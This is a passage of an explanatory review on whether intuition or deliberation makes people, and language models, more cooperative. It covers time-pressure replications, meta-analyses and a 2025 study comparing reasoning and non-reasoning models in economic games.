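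In Copenhagen, excluding people who didn't obey the time limits reversed the result. With everyone counted, the pressure group gave 53.5% of its money and the delay group gave 61.0%. Among those who obeyed the limits, the pressure group gave 73.3% and the delay group gave 60.0%.

### How excluding slow people can create an effect

Bouwmeester and colleagues think the gap among people who followed the timing instructions comes from comparing different kinds of people. Here is an example with invented numbers of how this can happen. Suppose 100 people face a deadline and another 100 have to wait. Each group has 50 quick people, who give 80% of their money, and 50 slow people, who give 50%. If timing has no effect on what anyone gives, both groups average 65%.

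Now suppose that all the quick people meet the deadline but only 10 of the slow people do. If the researchers exclude the 40 who were late, they are left with 50 people who give 80% and 10 who give 50%, an average of 75%. In the delay group everyone can wait, so the researchers exclude nobody and the average stays at 65%. The comparison shows a 10-point gap, although the deadline did not change anyone's contribution.

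The laboratories' results look much like this example. Bouwmeester and colleagues published each laboratory's number of participants and average contribution, before and after excluding people who broke the time limits. Combining these figures across laboratories gives the following approximate averages.

| | Decided within 10 seconds | Took longer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure group | 69% (618 people) | 56% (1,186 people) | 61% |
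| Delay group | 72% (134 people) | 61% (1,658 people) | 62% |

People who decided quickly gave about 70%, whether the researchers had told them to hurry or to wait. The compliant-only analysis compares the 69% given by people who hurried when told to (top left of the table) with the 61% given by people who waited when told to. It leaves out the slow, less generous people in the pressure group but keeps similar people in the delay group. The resulting gap of about 9 points is slightly smaller than the published 10.37 because these averages ignore differences between laboratories.

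The table alone cannot show why people who decided quickly gave more. They may have been generous people who found the choice easy, or they may have given more because they hadn't stopped to think. Krajbich and colleagues' work on decision times suggests a way to check. If speed reflects strength of preference, people who decide quickly should be more generous than others when most people lean towards giving, but not when people are evenly divided.

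The laboratories' figures fit this prediction fairly well. In the four laboratories with the lowest average contributions, between 47% and 53%, people who met the deadline gave at most about 4 points more than the pressure group as a whole. In 16 of the other 17 laboratories, they gave at least 6 points more. Some of these averages come from fewer than 20 people, so the pattern is only suggestive. The social heuristics hypothesis could also explain it if cooperative habits are stronger in some places than in others. In that case, the difference between the full pressure and delay groups should also have varied across laboratories, and Bouwmeester and colleagues found little sign that it did.

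### Whether missed deadlines hide a real effect

Rand interprets the same results differently. He stresses that the laboratories replicated his and his colleagues' published finding, since their result for compliant participants alone does not differ significantly from the original. He also argues that an intention-to-treat analysis understates any real effect when so many people miss the deadline.

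This second argument is arithmetically correct. Because researchers assign people to the two conditions at random, a difference between the full groups must come from the instructions. But that difference measures the effect of telling people to hurry, which is smaller than the effect of hurrying if many people miss the deadline. For example, if deciding in time raises a person's contribution by 6 points and missing the deadline changes nothing, a group in which a third of people decide in time will contribute only 2 points more on average.

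Rand uses this reasoning to work out how large the real effect could be. The confidence interval for the full groups extends up to 1.86 points, and 34.1% of the pressure group met the deadline. The largest effect on those people that fits the data is therefore

1.86 / 0.341 ≈ 5.45 percentage points

The same arithmetic also counts against treating the whole compliant-only gap as a real effect. If meeting the deadline had raised contributions by 10.37 points, the pressure group's average should have risen by 0.341 × 10.37, or about 3.5 points, which is outside the confidence interval. So either selection produced a good part of the gap, or the deadline lowered contributions among the people who missed it. To cancel out a real 10-point effect, it would have had to lower them by about 6 points.

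Rand thinks the clocks might have caused this. People who saw the countdown reach zero could still answer. He suggests that they might have decided their choice no longer counted and picked a contribution at random, been puzzled that the screen was still open and started to deliberate, or been annoyed with the experimenter. He acknowledges that he thought of these explanations after seeing the results. For many participants, the software recorded only the time at which they submitted their final answer, so he couldn't check whether they had changed their contribution after time ran out.

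He also ran two tests for selection. In the first, he looked for personal characteristics that could make people both quicker and more generous. People who obeyed the time limits were more likely to be men and to have spent less time reading the instructions, but neither characteristic was associated with higher contributions. Adjusting for all the measured characteristics, including trust, experience and understanding, slightly increased the gap among people who complied, to 11.8 points. This makes selection on those characteristics unlikely. But the laboratories didn't measure everything that might matter, such as how strongly each person already preferred giving.

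The second test compares laboratories. If missed deadlines dilute a real effect, excluding people who missed the deadline should increase the difference most where it is already large. If a third of people met the deadline, a real effect of 9 points would appear as 3 points in the full groups and grow by 6 after the exclusion, while a real effect of 3 points would appear as 1 and grow by 2. Across the laboratories, Rand found a positive correlation between the initial difference and its growth (r = 0.36), though it narrowly missed statistical significance. When he excluded people by how much they had given instead of how quickly they had decided, the correlation was negative (r = −0.56).

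This result is consistent with a real effect, but the test has two weaknesses. It relies on real differences between laboratories, and the observed differences were about as large as chance would produce. Choosing people by their contributions is also a much stronger form of selection than choosing them by speed, which is only loosely related to generosity.

Kvarven and colleagues examined the older data that Rand and colleagues had pooled in 2014. They report that the people who obeyed the time limits differed in their characteristics from the other participants. They add that even if the groups had matched on every measured characteristic, they might still have differed in unmeasured ways. They therefore include all participants in their own analysis.

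The multi-laboratory study therefore gives strong evidence that telling students to decide within 10 seconds doesn't noticeably change their average contribution. It doesn't rule out a modest effect on those who decide in time. Bouwmeester and colleagues recommend that future studies either use deadlines that people can meet or change how much people deliberate in some other way.

### Experiments in which most people met the deadline

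When nearly everyone obeys the time limits, the two analyses produce almost the same result. Compliance was already high in some early experiments. In Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's first experiment, only three people under pressure missed the limit, and the rest took about 4 seconds on average. The researchers found no significant effect of time pressure on cooperation, although each version of the game had few players.

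Kvarven and colleagues say that Tinghög's team also solved the problem, by telling participants about the time limit in the instructions, before the clock started. Rand left such studies out of his 2016 analysis because he thought the warning might affect how well people understood the game. Kvarven and colleagues include them, arguing that a time limit can affect understanding no matter when researchers announce it.

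Isler and colleagues designed their 2018 experiment to prevent missed deadlines. They recruited 935 people in the United Kingdom for a public goods game in which each person had 40 pence. Participants practised with the slider before reading the rules, so people under pressure didn't lose time learning how to use it. The researchers also warned participants that they would earn nothing from the game if they broke the time limit. As a result, 90.0% of the pressure group and 92.7% of the delay group obeyed their time limit. The pressure group took 6.9 seconds on average and the delay group took 32.9.

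Each participant read one of three sets of instructions. The short version closely followed the 2012 wording. The long version added the formulas and worked examples that economists often use. The third replaced the short version's examples with an on-screen calculator that let people try out different contributions. Isler and colleagues expected time pressure to increase giving with the short instructions and the calculator, but not with the long instructions, which might make everyone think analytically.

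| Instructions | Difference in contributions, pressure minus delay | 95% confidence interval | People who understood the conflict between self and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.44 points | −0.22 to 15.10 | 43.3% |
| Calculator | 4.75 points | −2.81 to 12.32 | 51.4% |
| Long | −0.49 points | −7.93 to 6.95 | 31.8% |

These differences include people who broke the time limits. Excluding them hardly changed the result for the short instructions, which was then 7.12 points. Isler and colleagues describe their experiment as the first independent evidence that time pressure increases cooperation. It is the best evidence for the hypothesis from outside Rand's group, because selection can explain little of a difference that remains when the analysis includes nearly everyone.

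The evidence is still fairly weak. With the short instructions, the difference was statistically significant in a test that ranks contributions, but the confidence interval for the average difference just includes zero. The effect was clearer, at 6.09 points, when the researchers combined the short instructions with the calculator. But averaged over all three versions, the difference is about 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The gap between the short and long versions could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that long instructions remove the effect.

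Isler and colleagues also tested whether confusion could explain the result. They put random time limits on the questions about the game and found that pressure did not significantly reduce the share of people who understood it. With the short instructions, time pressure increased giving among people who understood that keeping the money paid them more, but had no clear effect among those who didn't. The hypothesis predicts this, since deliberation can't lead people to choose selfishly if they have misunderstood which choice is selfish. But the 21 laboratories, with a much larger sample, had found no effect among people who understood the game.

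Everett and colleagues (2017) reached a conclusion closer to Rand's. *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior* reports that deliberation reduced cooperation even towards members of competing groups and after the researchers had removed selection bias. The experiment also included a control condition, which helps to separate the effect of time pressure from that of waiting. This is a reason not to treat the results from the 21 laboratories as conclusive. However, the preregistered studies, among which Kvarven and colleagues include this experiment, together show an average effect of only 0.79 points, which is not statistically significant.

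If missed deadlines obscured a substantial effect, studies with higher compliance should find larger differences in cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues looked for this relationship across their 82 experiments and again in the time-pressure experiments alone. Both times, the relationship was slightly positive but not statistically significant. These comparisons are indirect, because studies with high compliance may also differ in their participants or instructions.

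The design of the game may also matter. In the 2021 experiment by Isler, Gächter and colleagues, when the game involved taking tokens out of a pot, people with a 5-second limit cooperated slightly less than people who had to wait. When it involved putting tokens in, people with the limit were less likely to contribute nothing. If time pressure does make people more cooperative, the average effect is probably small and may depend on such details.

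## What the human experiments show when pooled

Most single experiments are too small to show whether intuition makes people slightly more cooperative, because chance differences between players can easily hide an effect of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate and gives the more precise ones more weight. The main meta-analyses of cooperation use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between experiments and estimates both its average and how much it varies.

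### The first large meta-analysis

In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Each study tried to make some people rely more on intuition and others more on deliberation. Pure cooperation was 17.3% higher when researchers promoted intuition, while strategic cooperation did not differ significantly. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts both results. Rand ran three statistical tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and leave out failures, and found no sign of it.

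The 17.3% appears to be a relative increase. Kvarven and colleagues express their own estimate as a share of Rand's, which implies that his was about 6.1 percentage points. His estimate excludes people who hadn't followed their instructions, and including them lowers it to about 4.2 points.

The result for strategic cooperation is harder to interpret. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) counts 51 experiments on pure cooperation in Rand's analysis, which would leave only 16 on strategic cooperation. With so few experiments, the analysis could miss an effect on strategic cooperation even if it were as large as the effect on pure cooperation. Strategic cooperation also includes decisions such as whether to send money to a partner in a trust game, where the most profitable choice depends on what the partner will do. Deliberation could lead people who expect the partner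 to return enough money to send more, and people who don't to send less, with little change on average.

### More experiments and a smaller effect

Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. These included 44 of Rand's 51 experiments on pure cooperation, along with newer ones such as those from the 21 laboratories in the replication report. When they counted all participants, they found that promoting intuition raised cooperation by an average of 2.19 percentage points, about half of Rand's estimate for the same kind of analysis.

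The effects varied far more than chance would produce. Kvarven and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 27.08, which gives a standard deviation of √27.08, or about 5.2 points. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie in the range

2.19 ± 1.96 × 5.2, or roughly −8 to +12 percentage points

On the same assumption, promoting intuition would reduce cooperation in about a third of experiments.

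Kvarven and colleagues then compared the methods. Time pressure had an average effect of about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Emotion induction had an effect 14.9 points larger, or about 15.5 points. No other method differed significantly from time pressure. Only six of the 82 experiments used emotion induction, but leaving them out changed the overall result. In the table below, p is the probability of finding an average at least this far from zero if intuition had no effect.

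| Experiments included | Average effect on cooperation | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 2.19 points | 0.005 |
| All except emotion induction | 1.0 point | 0.076 |
| All except emotion induction and time pressure | 1.62 points | 0.177 |

Removing the six experiments also reduced the variance of the true effects from 27.08 to 4.43, which narrowed the range from −8 to +12 points to roughly −3 to +5. The earlier range was misleading because most of the spread came from combining a large group of experiments with an average effect of about 1 point and a small group with an average of about 15, not from wide variation across all kinds of experiments.

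An effect of 1 or 2 points is very hard to study. Kvarven and colleagues assume that individual contributions have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, an experiment with two equal groups then needs this many people in total:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40 / effect)²

Reliably detecting an effect of 1.8 points, the largest estimate in any of their analyses without emotion induction, would take 15,486 people. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take 50,176. By the same formula, the 3,596 participants in the 21 laboratories were enough to reliably detect an effect of about 3.7 points, but not one much smaller.

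Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. The original 2012 laboratory study had 211 participants, and with that number a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.8 points, any significant result from an experiment of that size overstates it at least sixfold.

### What emotion induction measures

In emotion-induction experiments, researchers tell some participants to rely on emotion or follow their heart, and others to rely on reason. *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation* (Levine, Barasch and colleagues, 2018), which Rand co-wrote, reports several of these experiments.

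Kvarven and colleagues suspect that such instructions create a demand effect by showing participants which answer the researchers want. People may take a request to use their heart as encouragement to be nice, and a request to use their brain as advice to work out what pays and avoid being gullible. A deadline is less likely to cause a demand effect, because people given 10 seconds to decide may guess that the study is about speed but can't easily tell whether the researchers expect them to give more or less. Capraro has the same concern about any prompt that mentions intuition or deliberation, and notes that Rand raised it himself in 2016.

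Another possibility is that emotion induction is the only method that makes people rely on intuition. Isler and Yilmaz's tests offer some support, since an instruction to rely on emotion lowered scores on reasoning problems about 1.4 times as much as a 10-second deadline did. But emotion induction's effect on cooperation is about 25 times that of time pressure. Missed deadlines can't explain the gap either. If only a third of people under time pressure had decided in time, correcting for this would raise the effect of time pressure from 0.6 to about 2 points, still far below the 15 points for emotion induction.

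The instructions might also make people more sympathetic towards the other players without changing how much they deliberate. The effect would then be real, but caused by emotion. Kvarven and colleagues point out that the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason in advance to expect an appeal to emotion to bring out cooperative habits when time pressure, memory tasks and tiring tasks did not.

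An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving the same instructions in a public goods game where contributing earns each player the most. The social heuristics hypothesis does not predict that an appeal to emotion would raise contributions there. If the appeal works by telling people to be nice, contributions should still rise. Capraro suggests subtler prompts that avoid words such as "intuition". In 2019, he knew of no experiment that had used them for this kind of decision.

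### Rand's reply

*Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 91 experiments, written in response to an early version of Kvarven and colleagues' paper. Including all participants, Rand found that promoting intuition raised pure cooperation by 3.1 percentage points. He agreed that emotion induction had a larger effect than the other methods, but without it he still found a statistically significant increase of 1.6 points (p = 0.009).

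Rand objected to excluding games in which players move one after the other. In a one-shot trust game, for instance, the second player earns the most by returning nothing, so Rand counts returning money as pure cooperation. He also included two field experiments that varied how much time people had to return a stranger's lost glove.

Kvarven and colleagues report no significant effect after adding sequential games to their data and excluding emotion induction. They left out the glove experiments because no money was involved. According to Capraro, they also regarded returning a glove as altruism, since its owner cannot return the favour.

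Rand's wider definition suits his hypothesis, which applies to any help that usually benefits the helper in daily life. But it also combines contributions to a shared pot, repayments to a particular person and an errand in the street into one average.

The two sides disagree more about whether the effect is statistically significant than about its size. Their reported averages and p-values imply the following approximate confidence intervals for the experiments without emotion induction.

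| | Average effect | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kvarven and colleagues | 1.0 point | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| Rand | 1.6 points | 0.4 to 2.8 |

The two intervals mostly overlap, although one just includes zero and the other just excludes it. On either estimate, players with 100 points each would contribute an average of 1 or 2 points more when researchers promote intuition. The effect on people who followed their instructions could be somewhat larger.

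### Opposite effects that could cancel out

Once Kvarven and colleagues excluded emotion induction, results varied little between experiments, which is evidence against large differences from one place or design to another. It is much weaker evidence against generous and selfish people reacting in opposite ways, because those reactions will cancel out to a similar degree in each experiment if the mix of the two groups is similar.

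Some of the experiments Capraro reviews looked for such differences. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2018) used money to enforce time limits in a one-shot public goods game. People in the delay group earned €1 for waiting at least 10 seconds, while people under time pressure lost 30 cents for every second they took. Time pressure had no effect on average, but it made prosocial people more generous and competitive people, who want to do better than others, less generous. People who cared only about their own earnings did not change. These results resemble what Chen and Krajbich found in dictator games and fit the association between decision times and social value orientation that Andrighetto and colleagues reported.

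Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest that people first follow their own inclination and then, given time, adjust to what they think is the norm. If so, deliberation should make selfish people more cooperative. The social heuristics hypothesis doesn't predict this for any group, so studying selfish players could help distinguish the two accounts.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on how much cooperation benefits the partner. Capraro reports that Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle (2017) varied this benefit in a prisoner's dilemma. Time pressure increased cooperation when the benefit was less than twice the cost of cooperating, and mostly reduced it when the benefit was more than four times the cost. Kessler and colleagues suggest that people who think longer put more weight on the total gain. If so, an average across games with different benefits would mix increases with decreases.

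The three meta-analyses of cooperation all leave out an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018) that favours the self-control account. They applied a weak electric current to a part of the right prefrontal cortex involved in planning and self-restraint. Compared with a group that received a sham treatment, participants contributed more to a public good when the current activated this area and less when it inhibited it. The game lasted several rounds, but players saw no results between rounds, so they had little opportunity to respond to one another.

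None of these findings is secure yet. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance, and such results can easily conflict, as they do in experiments on foreign-language use. In one study, Dutch participants contributed less when they read the instructions in English than in Dutch. In another, Dutch women cooperated more in a foreign language, while men showed a non-significant change in the other direction.

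### Giving to people who make no decision

In *Altruism, fast and slow*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) similarly combined 60 experiments on altruism, in which 12,574 people divided money with a passive recipient, either another participant or a charity. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. The average effect was also close to zero for each method: cognitive load, time pressure, depletion and prompts to rely on intuition.

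The effect was statistically significant in 13 of the 60 experiments, a decrease in eight and an increase in five. Chance alone would produce about three such results. Fromell and colleagues think most of the conflicting findings are false positives, but some of the effects must be real unless researchers reported results selectively or tried several analyses.

The pooled experiments show no sign that the effect of promoting intuition on generosity depended on the amount of money, the type of participant or the country. It may depend on how the choice was presented. The effect was more positive, by about 0.3 standard deviations, when people could take money that already belonged to the recipient. However, only eight experiments used taking, and the difference was significant in just one of the two main analyses. The difference fits Banker's explanation of tired dictators, in which people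 who think less stay closer to the division they start with.

Gender had seemed to explain much more. In *Social heuristics and social roles*, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues argued that people expect women to be altruistic and punish them more than they punish men for not being so, so women may acquire altruism as a habit. In their analysis of 22 experiments, promoting intuition increased giving among women but not among men. Fromell and colleagues repeated the test with 32 other experiments and 18 of the original 22, leaving out four that had deceived participants. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

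| Experiments | Effect among women | Effect among men |
|---|---|---|
| 18 from the earlier analysis | 0.135 (p = 0.003) | −0.078 (p = 0.087) |
| 32 others | −0.070 (p = 0.139) | −0.066 (p = 0.063) |
| All 50 | −0.008 (p = 0.843) | −0.079 (p = 0.002) |

The effect among women did not appear in the additional experiments. Across all 50 experiments, promoting intuition made men slightly less generous, but the difference between men and women was not significant. Fromell and colleagues warn that the result for men could also be a false positive.

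A new experiment tested for conflict between intuition and deliberation in either direction. If people have to override an impulse, generous or selfish, when they choose between their own gain and someone else's, a series of such choices should tire them. Dictators made 16 decisions. For one group, the option that paid the dictator more always paid the recipient less, such as £12 for the dictator and nothing for the recipient instead of £8 each. For the other group, one option was always best for both. Everyone then did a Stroop task, which requires naming the colour a word appears in while ignoring the different colour it names.

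Fromell and colleagues found no evidence that difficult choices in the dictator game left dictators with less willpower for the Stroop task. This counts against an inner struggle to override either a selfish or a generous impulse, but only if willpower runs down with use. Capraro notes that meta-analyses correcting for publication bias have cast doubt on this idea, so the dictators might have struggled with their choices without doing worse on the Stroop task.

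### Intuition as self-preservation

Capraro reviewed research on cooperation, altruism, honesty, moral dilemmas, and reward and punishment. In 2019 he tried to explain most of the results by extending the social heuristics hypothesis to all one-shot games. In his version, people who deliberate play a Nash equilibrium of the game in front of them, which is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. People who rely on intuition play an equilibrium of the everyday situation that the game resembles, which may be repeated and have somewhat different payoffs.

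In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, deliberation therefore leads to defection, while intuition can lead to cooperation. Intuition can also lead to defection, because everyone defecting is an equilibrium of the repeated game too. To predict that intuition favors cooperation, the theory must also assume that people have learned a cooperative equilibrium.

The later version, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), is a meta-analysis with a different emphasis. It argues that intuition favours habits related to self-preservation, not a general impulse to help strangers. In this view, people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, especially when harming others could be risky for themselves, and dislike ending up with less than others.

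This account could explain why intuition increases cooperation so little. A player who keeps everything in a public goods game always ends up ahead of those who give, so someone who dislikes falling behind has a reason to keep the money even without calculating what earns the most. It also fits Wagner and colleagues' finding that tired players made higher offers in the ultimatum game, which are less likely to be rejected.

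A reluctance to harm others should also make people who rely on intuition hesitate to take money that belongs to someone else or to the group. The dictator experiments that involved taking suggest that it does. But in the public goods game that Isler, Gächter and colleagues tested in 2021, people with a 5-second limit took slightly more from the pot than people who had to wait. Capraro's account also draws on other researchers' earlier experiments, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Researchers could test the account with a game in which givers can never end up with less than the other players. If fear of falling behind holds back intuitive giving, promoting intuition should have a more positive effect on giving there than in the standard game.

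## The case that reasoning makes language models less cooperative

In pooled experiments with people, excluding those that used emotion induction, encouraging intuition raises contributions by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University found far larger differences between language models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (November 2025). One model cooperated in all 100 runs of a prisoner's dilemma when it answered directly and in none when it reasoned first.

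In the preprint, Li and Shirado also considered the reverse pattern possible, "spontaneous greed and calculated giving". A model might initially favour keeping its points, which benefits it individually, but choose to give after further reasoning because everyone does better if everyone gives. In three experiments, they prompted one model to reason more, compared models that reason with models that don't, and put both kinds in the same groups.

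### Prompting GPT-4o to reason

In the first experiment, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, played a single round of the four-person public goods game. Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different choices.

| How GPT-4o answered | Runs in which it gave |
|---|---|
| Directly | 96% |
| After 5 or 6 reasoning steps | slightly under 40% |
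| After 15 reasoning steps | 33% |
| After reflecting on its first answer | about 41% |

The researchers repeated each request until GPT-4o had written the required number of steps. Most of the fall in cooperation came with the first five or six steps, and further steps lowered it only a little more.

Li and Shirado report that asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer lowered the cooperation rate by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, because each condition had 100 runs and a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. The rate therefore fell from 96% to about 41%.

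These differences are much too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 33% extends only about 9 points in each direction. But all the runs come from one model playing one game, so although they show that the prompts reliably changed GPT-4o's behaviour, they don't show that reasoning has the same effect on other models.

The change would also lower the scores of a group of such players. If four copies of GPT-4o play together and each gives with probability q, each earns 100 + 100q points on average. Each would therefore average 196 points at the direct-answer rate and 133 at the rate after 15 steps.

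### Comparing models with and without reasoning

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado compared non-reasoning and reasoning versions of models from five companies. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o. DeepSeek published its technical report on R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba published its report on Qwen3, the newest model family in the experiment, in May 2025. According to the preprint, o1 took an average of 25.9 seconds to answer, while GPT-4o took 1.9.

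This time the researchers did not set a number of steps or a format. The models answered in plain text, and when an answer was longer than the name of an option, GPT-4o identified the choice. Each version played each game 100 times. The table shows the results without reasoning before the arrow and with reasoning after it.

| Models | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: runs with cooperation | Public goods game: runs with cooperation |
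|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0% → 9.9% | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The reasoning version was less generous in all 15 comparisons, and Li and Shirado report a statistically significant difference in 14 of them. The exception is DeepSeek in the prisoner's dilemma. Even when it answered directly, V3 cooperated in only 3 runs, so R1, the reasoning version, had almost no room to cooperate less.

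Claude's results in the two all-or-nothing games are weak evidence too. With thinking, Claude cooperated in 4 fewer runs of the prisoner's dilemma and 6 fewer runs of the public goods game. The test that Li and Shirado used gives p-values just below the usual significance threshold for both differences, but it is unreliable when so few runs end in defection. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives p-values of about 0.12 and 0.065. Chance could therefore explain these two differences, though not Claude's smaller gifts in the dictator game.

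The Claude and Qwen results matter most for judging the size of the effect, because each compares the same model with thinking switched on and off. In the prisoner's dilemma, thinking eliminated Qwen's cooperation but left Claude's almost intact, so the effect of reasoning on cooperation varies between models.

Models with similar average gifts in the dictator game can also behave differently. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 of 100 runs, while o1 gave nothing in 16. Li and Shirado report that o1 gave 42.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points. These figures match what we would see if o1 had given exactly half in the other 84 runs. So o1 apparently split the points equally, as GPT-4o did, whenever it didn't keep them all. With DeepSeek's R1, reasoning instead reduced generosity consistently, and the model gave away about 28% with little variation from run to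 run.

It is also odd that o1 usually shared its points in the dictator game but usually kept them in the other two. A player who gives 50 points in the dictator game loses 50 and the recipient gains 50. A player who gives everything in the public goods game also loses 50 overall, but the other three players gain 150 between them. A player who cared about the total would therefore be more willing to give in the public goods game. Perhaps o1 tends to divide points equally when it controls the whole outcome, but avoids giving when the others might keep their points and end up with more.

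### What newer models do

All the models in this experiment are now more than a year old, and newer ones do not show the same clear contrast. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in one-shot dilemmas, and the recent ones defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but it kept its points in about 80% of its public goods decisions. In Li and Shirado's experiment, it had given its points in 96 of 100 runs. A likely reason for the difference is that Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points and asked all but one to write out its reasoning.

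The results differ again in repeated games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Three recent reasoning models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, and three older non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, cooperated in 43% to 57%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models and found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%.

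These studies make it risky to apply the numbers from 2025 to current models. They don't show that Li and Shirado were wrong about the models they tested, because the studies changed the instructions or the game as well as the models.

### Punishing players who don't cooperate

Li and Shirado also tested whether reasoning makes models less willing to punish. Punishment can sustain cooperation, but the punisher gives up some of its own payoff while the whole group shares the benefit. A selfish player therefore has a reason to leave punishing, like giving, to others.

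In the ultimatum game, the model sets the minimum share of 100 points it will accept from a partner. A higher minimum means it will give up more points to punish a low offer.

In the other two games, the model decides whether to give up 6 points to remove 30 from someone who behaved selfishly. In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In third-party punishment, the model is a bystander when one player gains 30 points by making another lose 50.

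| Models, without → with reasoning | Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer, in points | Second-party game: runs with punishment | Third-party game: runs with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
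| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

With reasoning, every model punished a partner less often for failing to return its gift. In the other two games, the OpenAI, Google and Alibaba models again punished less, while the DeepSeek and Anthropic models punished more, although the differences for OpenAI and Google in the ultimatum game were not statistically significant. Li and Shirado suggest that the effect of reasoning on punishment depends on the model, and that deciding whether to enforce a norm is more complicated than deciding whether to give.

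The mixed results on punishment are probably due in part to how the games measure it. V3 and Claude already punished in at least 95 of 100 third-party runs when they answered directly, so their increases of 5 and 3 runs are necessarily small. In the ultimatum game, a higher minimum need not reflect concern for fairness. The prompt leaves open whether the same partners will meet again, so a player could refuse a low offer to get a better one later. Reasoning could lead a model to consider this, or to conclude more simply that any offer above zero is worth taking.

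DeepSeek's R1 is the hardest model to describe as selfish. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but the lowest offer it would accept averaged about 22 points, more than twice V3's minimum. A player who wanted only to maximise its points and expected no further meetings would accept an offer of 1 point.

The punishment games also help to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o cooperated simply because cooperating was the first option. Li and Shirado always listed cooperating or punishing as Option A, and they acknowledge that models can favour an option because of its position. But GPT-4o chose Option A in 96 runs of the public goods game and in only 13 runs of the second-party punishment game.

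### Mixed groups over ten rounds

A model that keeps its points might simply be playing better, as reasoning models do on many other tasks. To test whether keeping points earned more points in the long run, Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. They tested every mix of GPT-4o and o1, from four copies of GPT-4o to four copies of o1, and ran each mix 100 times.

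In each round, every player received 100 points, then learned how many others had given and how much it had earned. Players could also look back over all earlier rounds. The researchers fixed the amount at 100 points because o1 had cooperated somewhat more in preliminary tests when it had more points. They did not tell the players that the game would repeat or how many rounds it would last, which avoids end-of-game effects. The preprint gives a second reason, which is that the models might have learned from published research that cooperation is advantageous in repeated games.

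Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o cooperated at a very high rate throughout, while those made up entirely of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. Li and Shirado report average total earnings of 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups.

Those totals can't include the points that players kept, because four players who never give already have 4 × 100 × 10 = 4,000 points between them after ten rounds. They also can't be the average for one player, which must lie between 1,000 points if nobody ever gives and 2,000 if everyone always does.

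They do match the group's gain compared with everyone keeping all their points. Each 100-point contribution is doubled, so it adds 100 points to the group's earnings. Four players can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so the maximum gain is 4,000 points. This reading is inferred from the rules of the game. Li and Shirado don't give this explanation, but it produces cooperation rates close to the ones they report.

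| | Four GPT-4o players | Four o1 players |
|---|---|---|
| Reported earnings | 3,932 | 740 |
| Implied contributions, out of 40 | 39.3 | 7.4 |
| Implied cooperation rate | 98% | 19% |
| Implied earnings including the original points | 7,932 | 4,740 |

The size of the effect depends on which earnings one compares. *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* (Petrova, 2025) quotes Li as saying that reasoning models reduced the collective performance of cooperative models by 81%. Because 740 is 81% lower than 3,932, the figure seems to compare groups without any o1 players to groups without any GPT-4o players, which doesn't measure how much o1 harmed GPT-4o. If the original points count as earnings, the difference between the two groups is about 40%.

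The mixed groups show the harm more directly. At the start, GPT-4o gave about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. These two rates let us calculate each player's expected earnings in the first round.

| Group | Each GPT-4o player | Each o1 player | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 780 |
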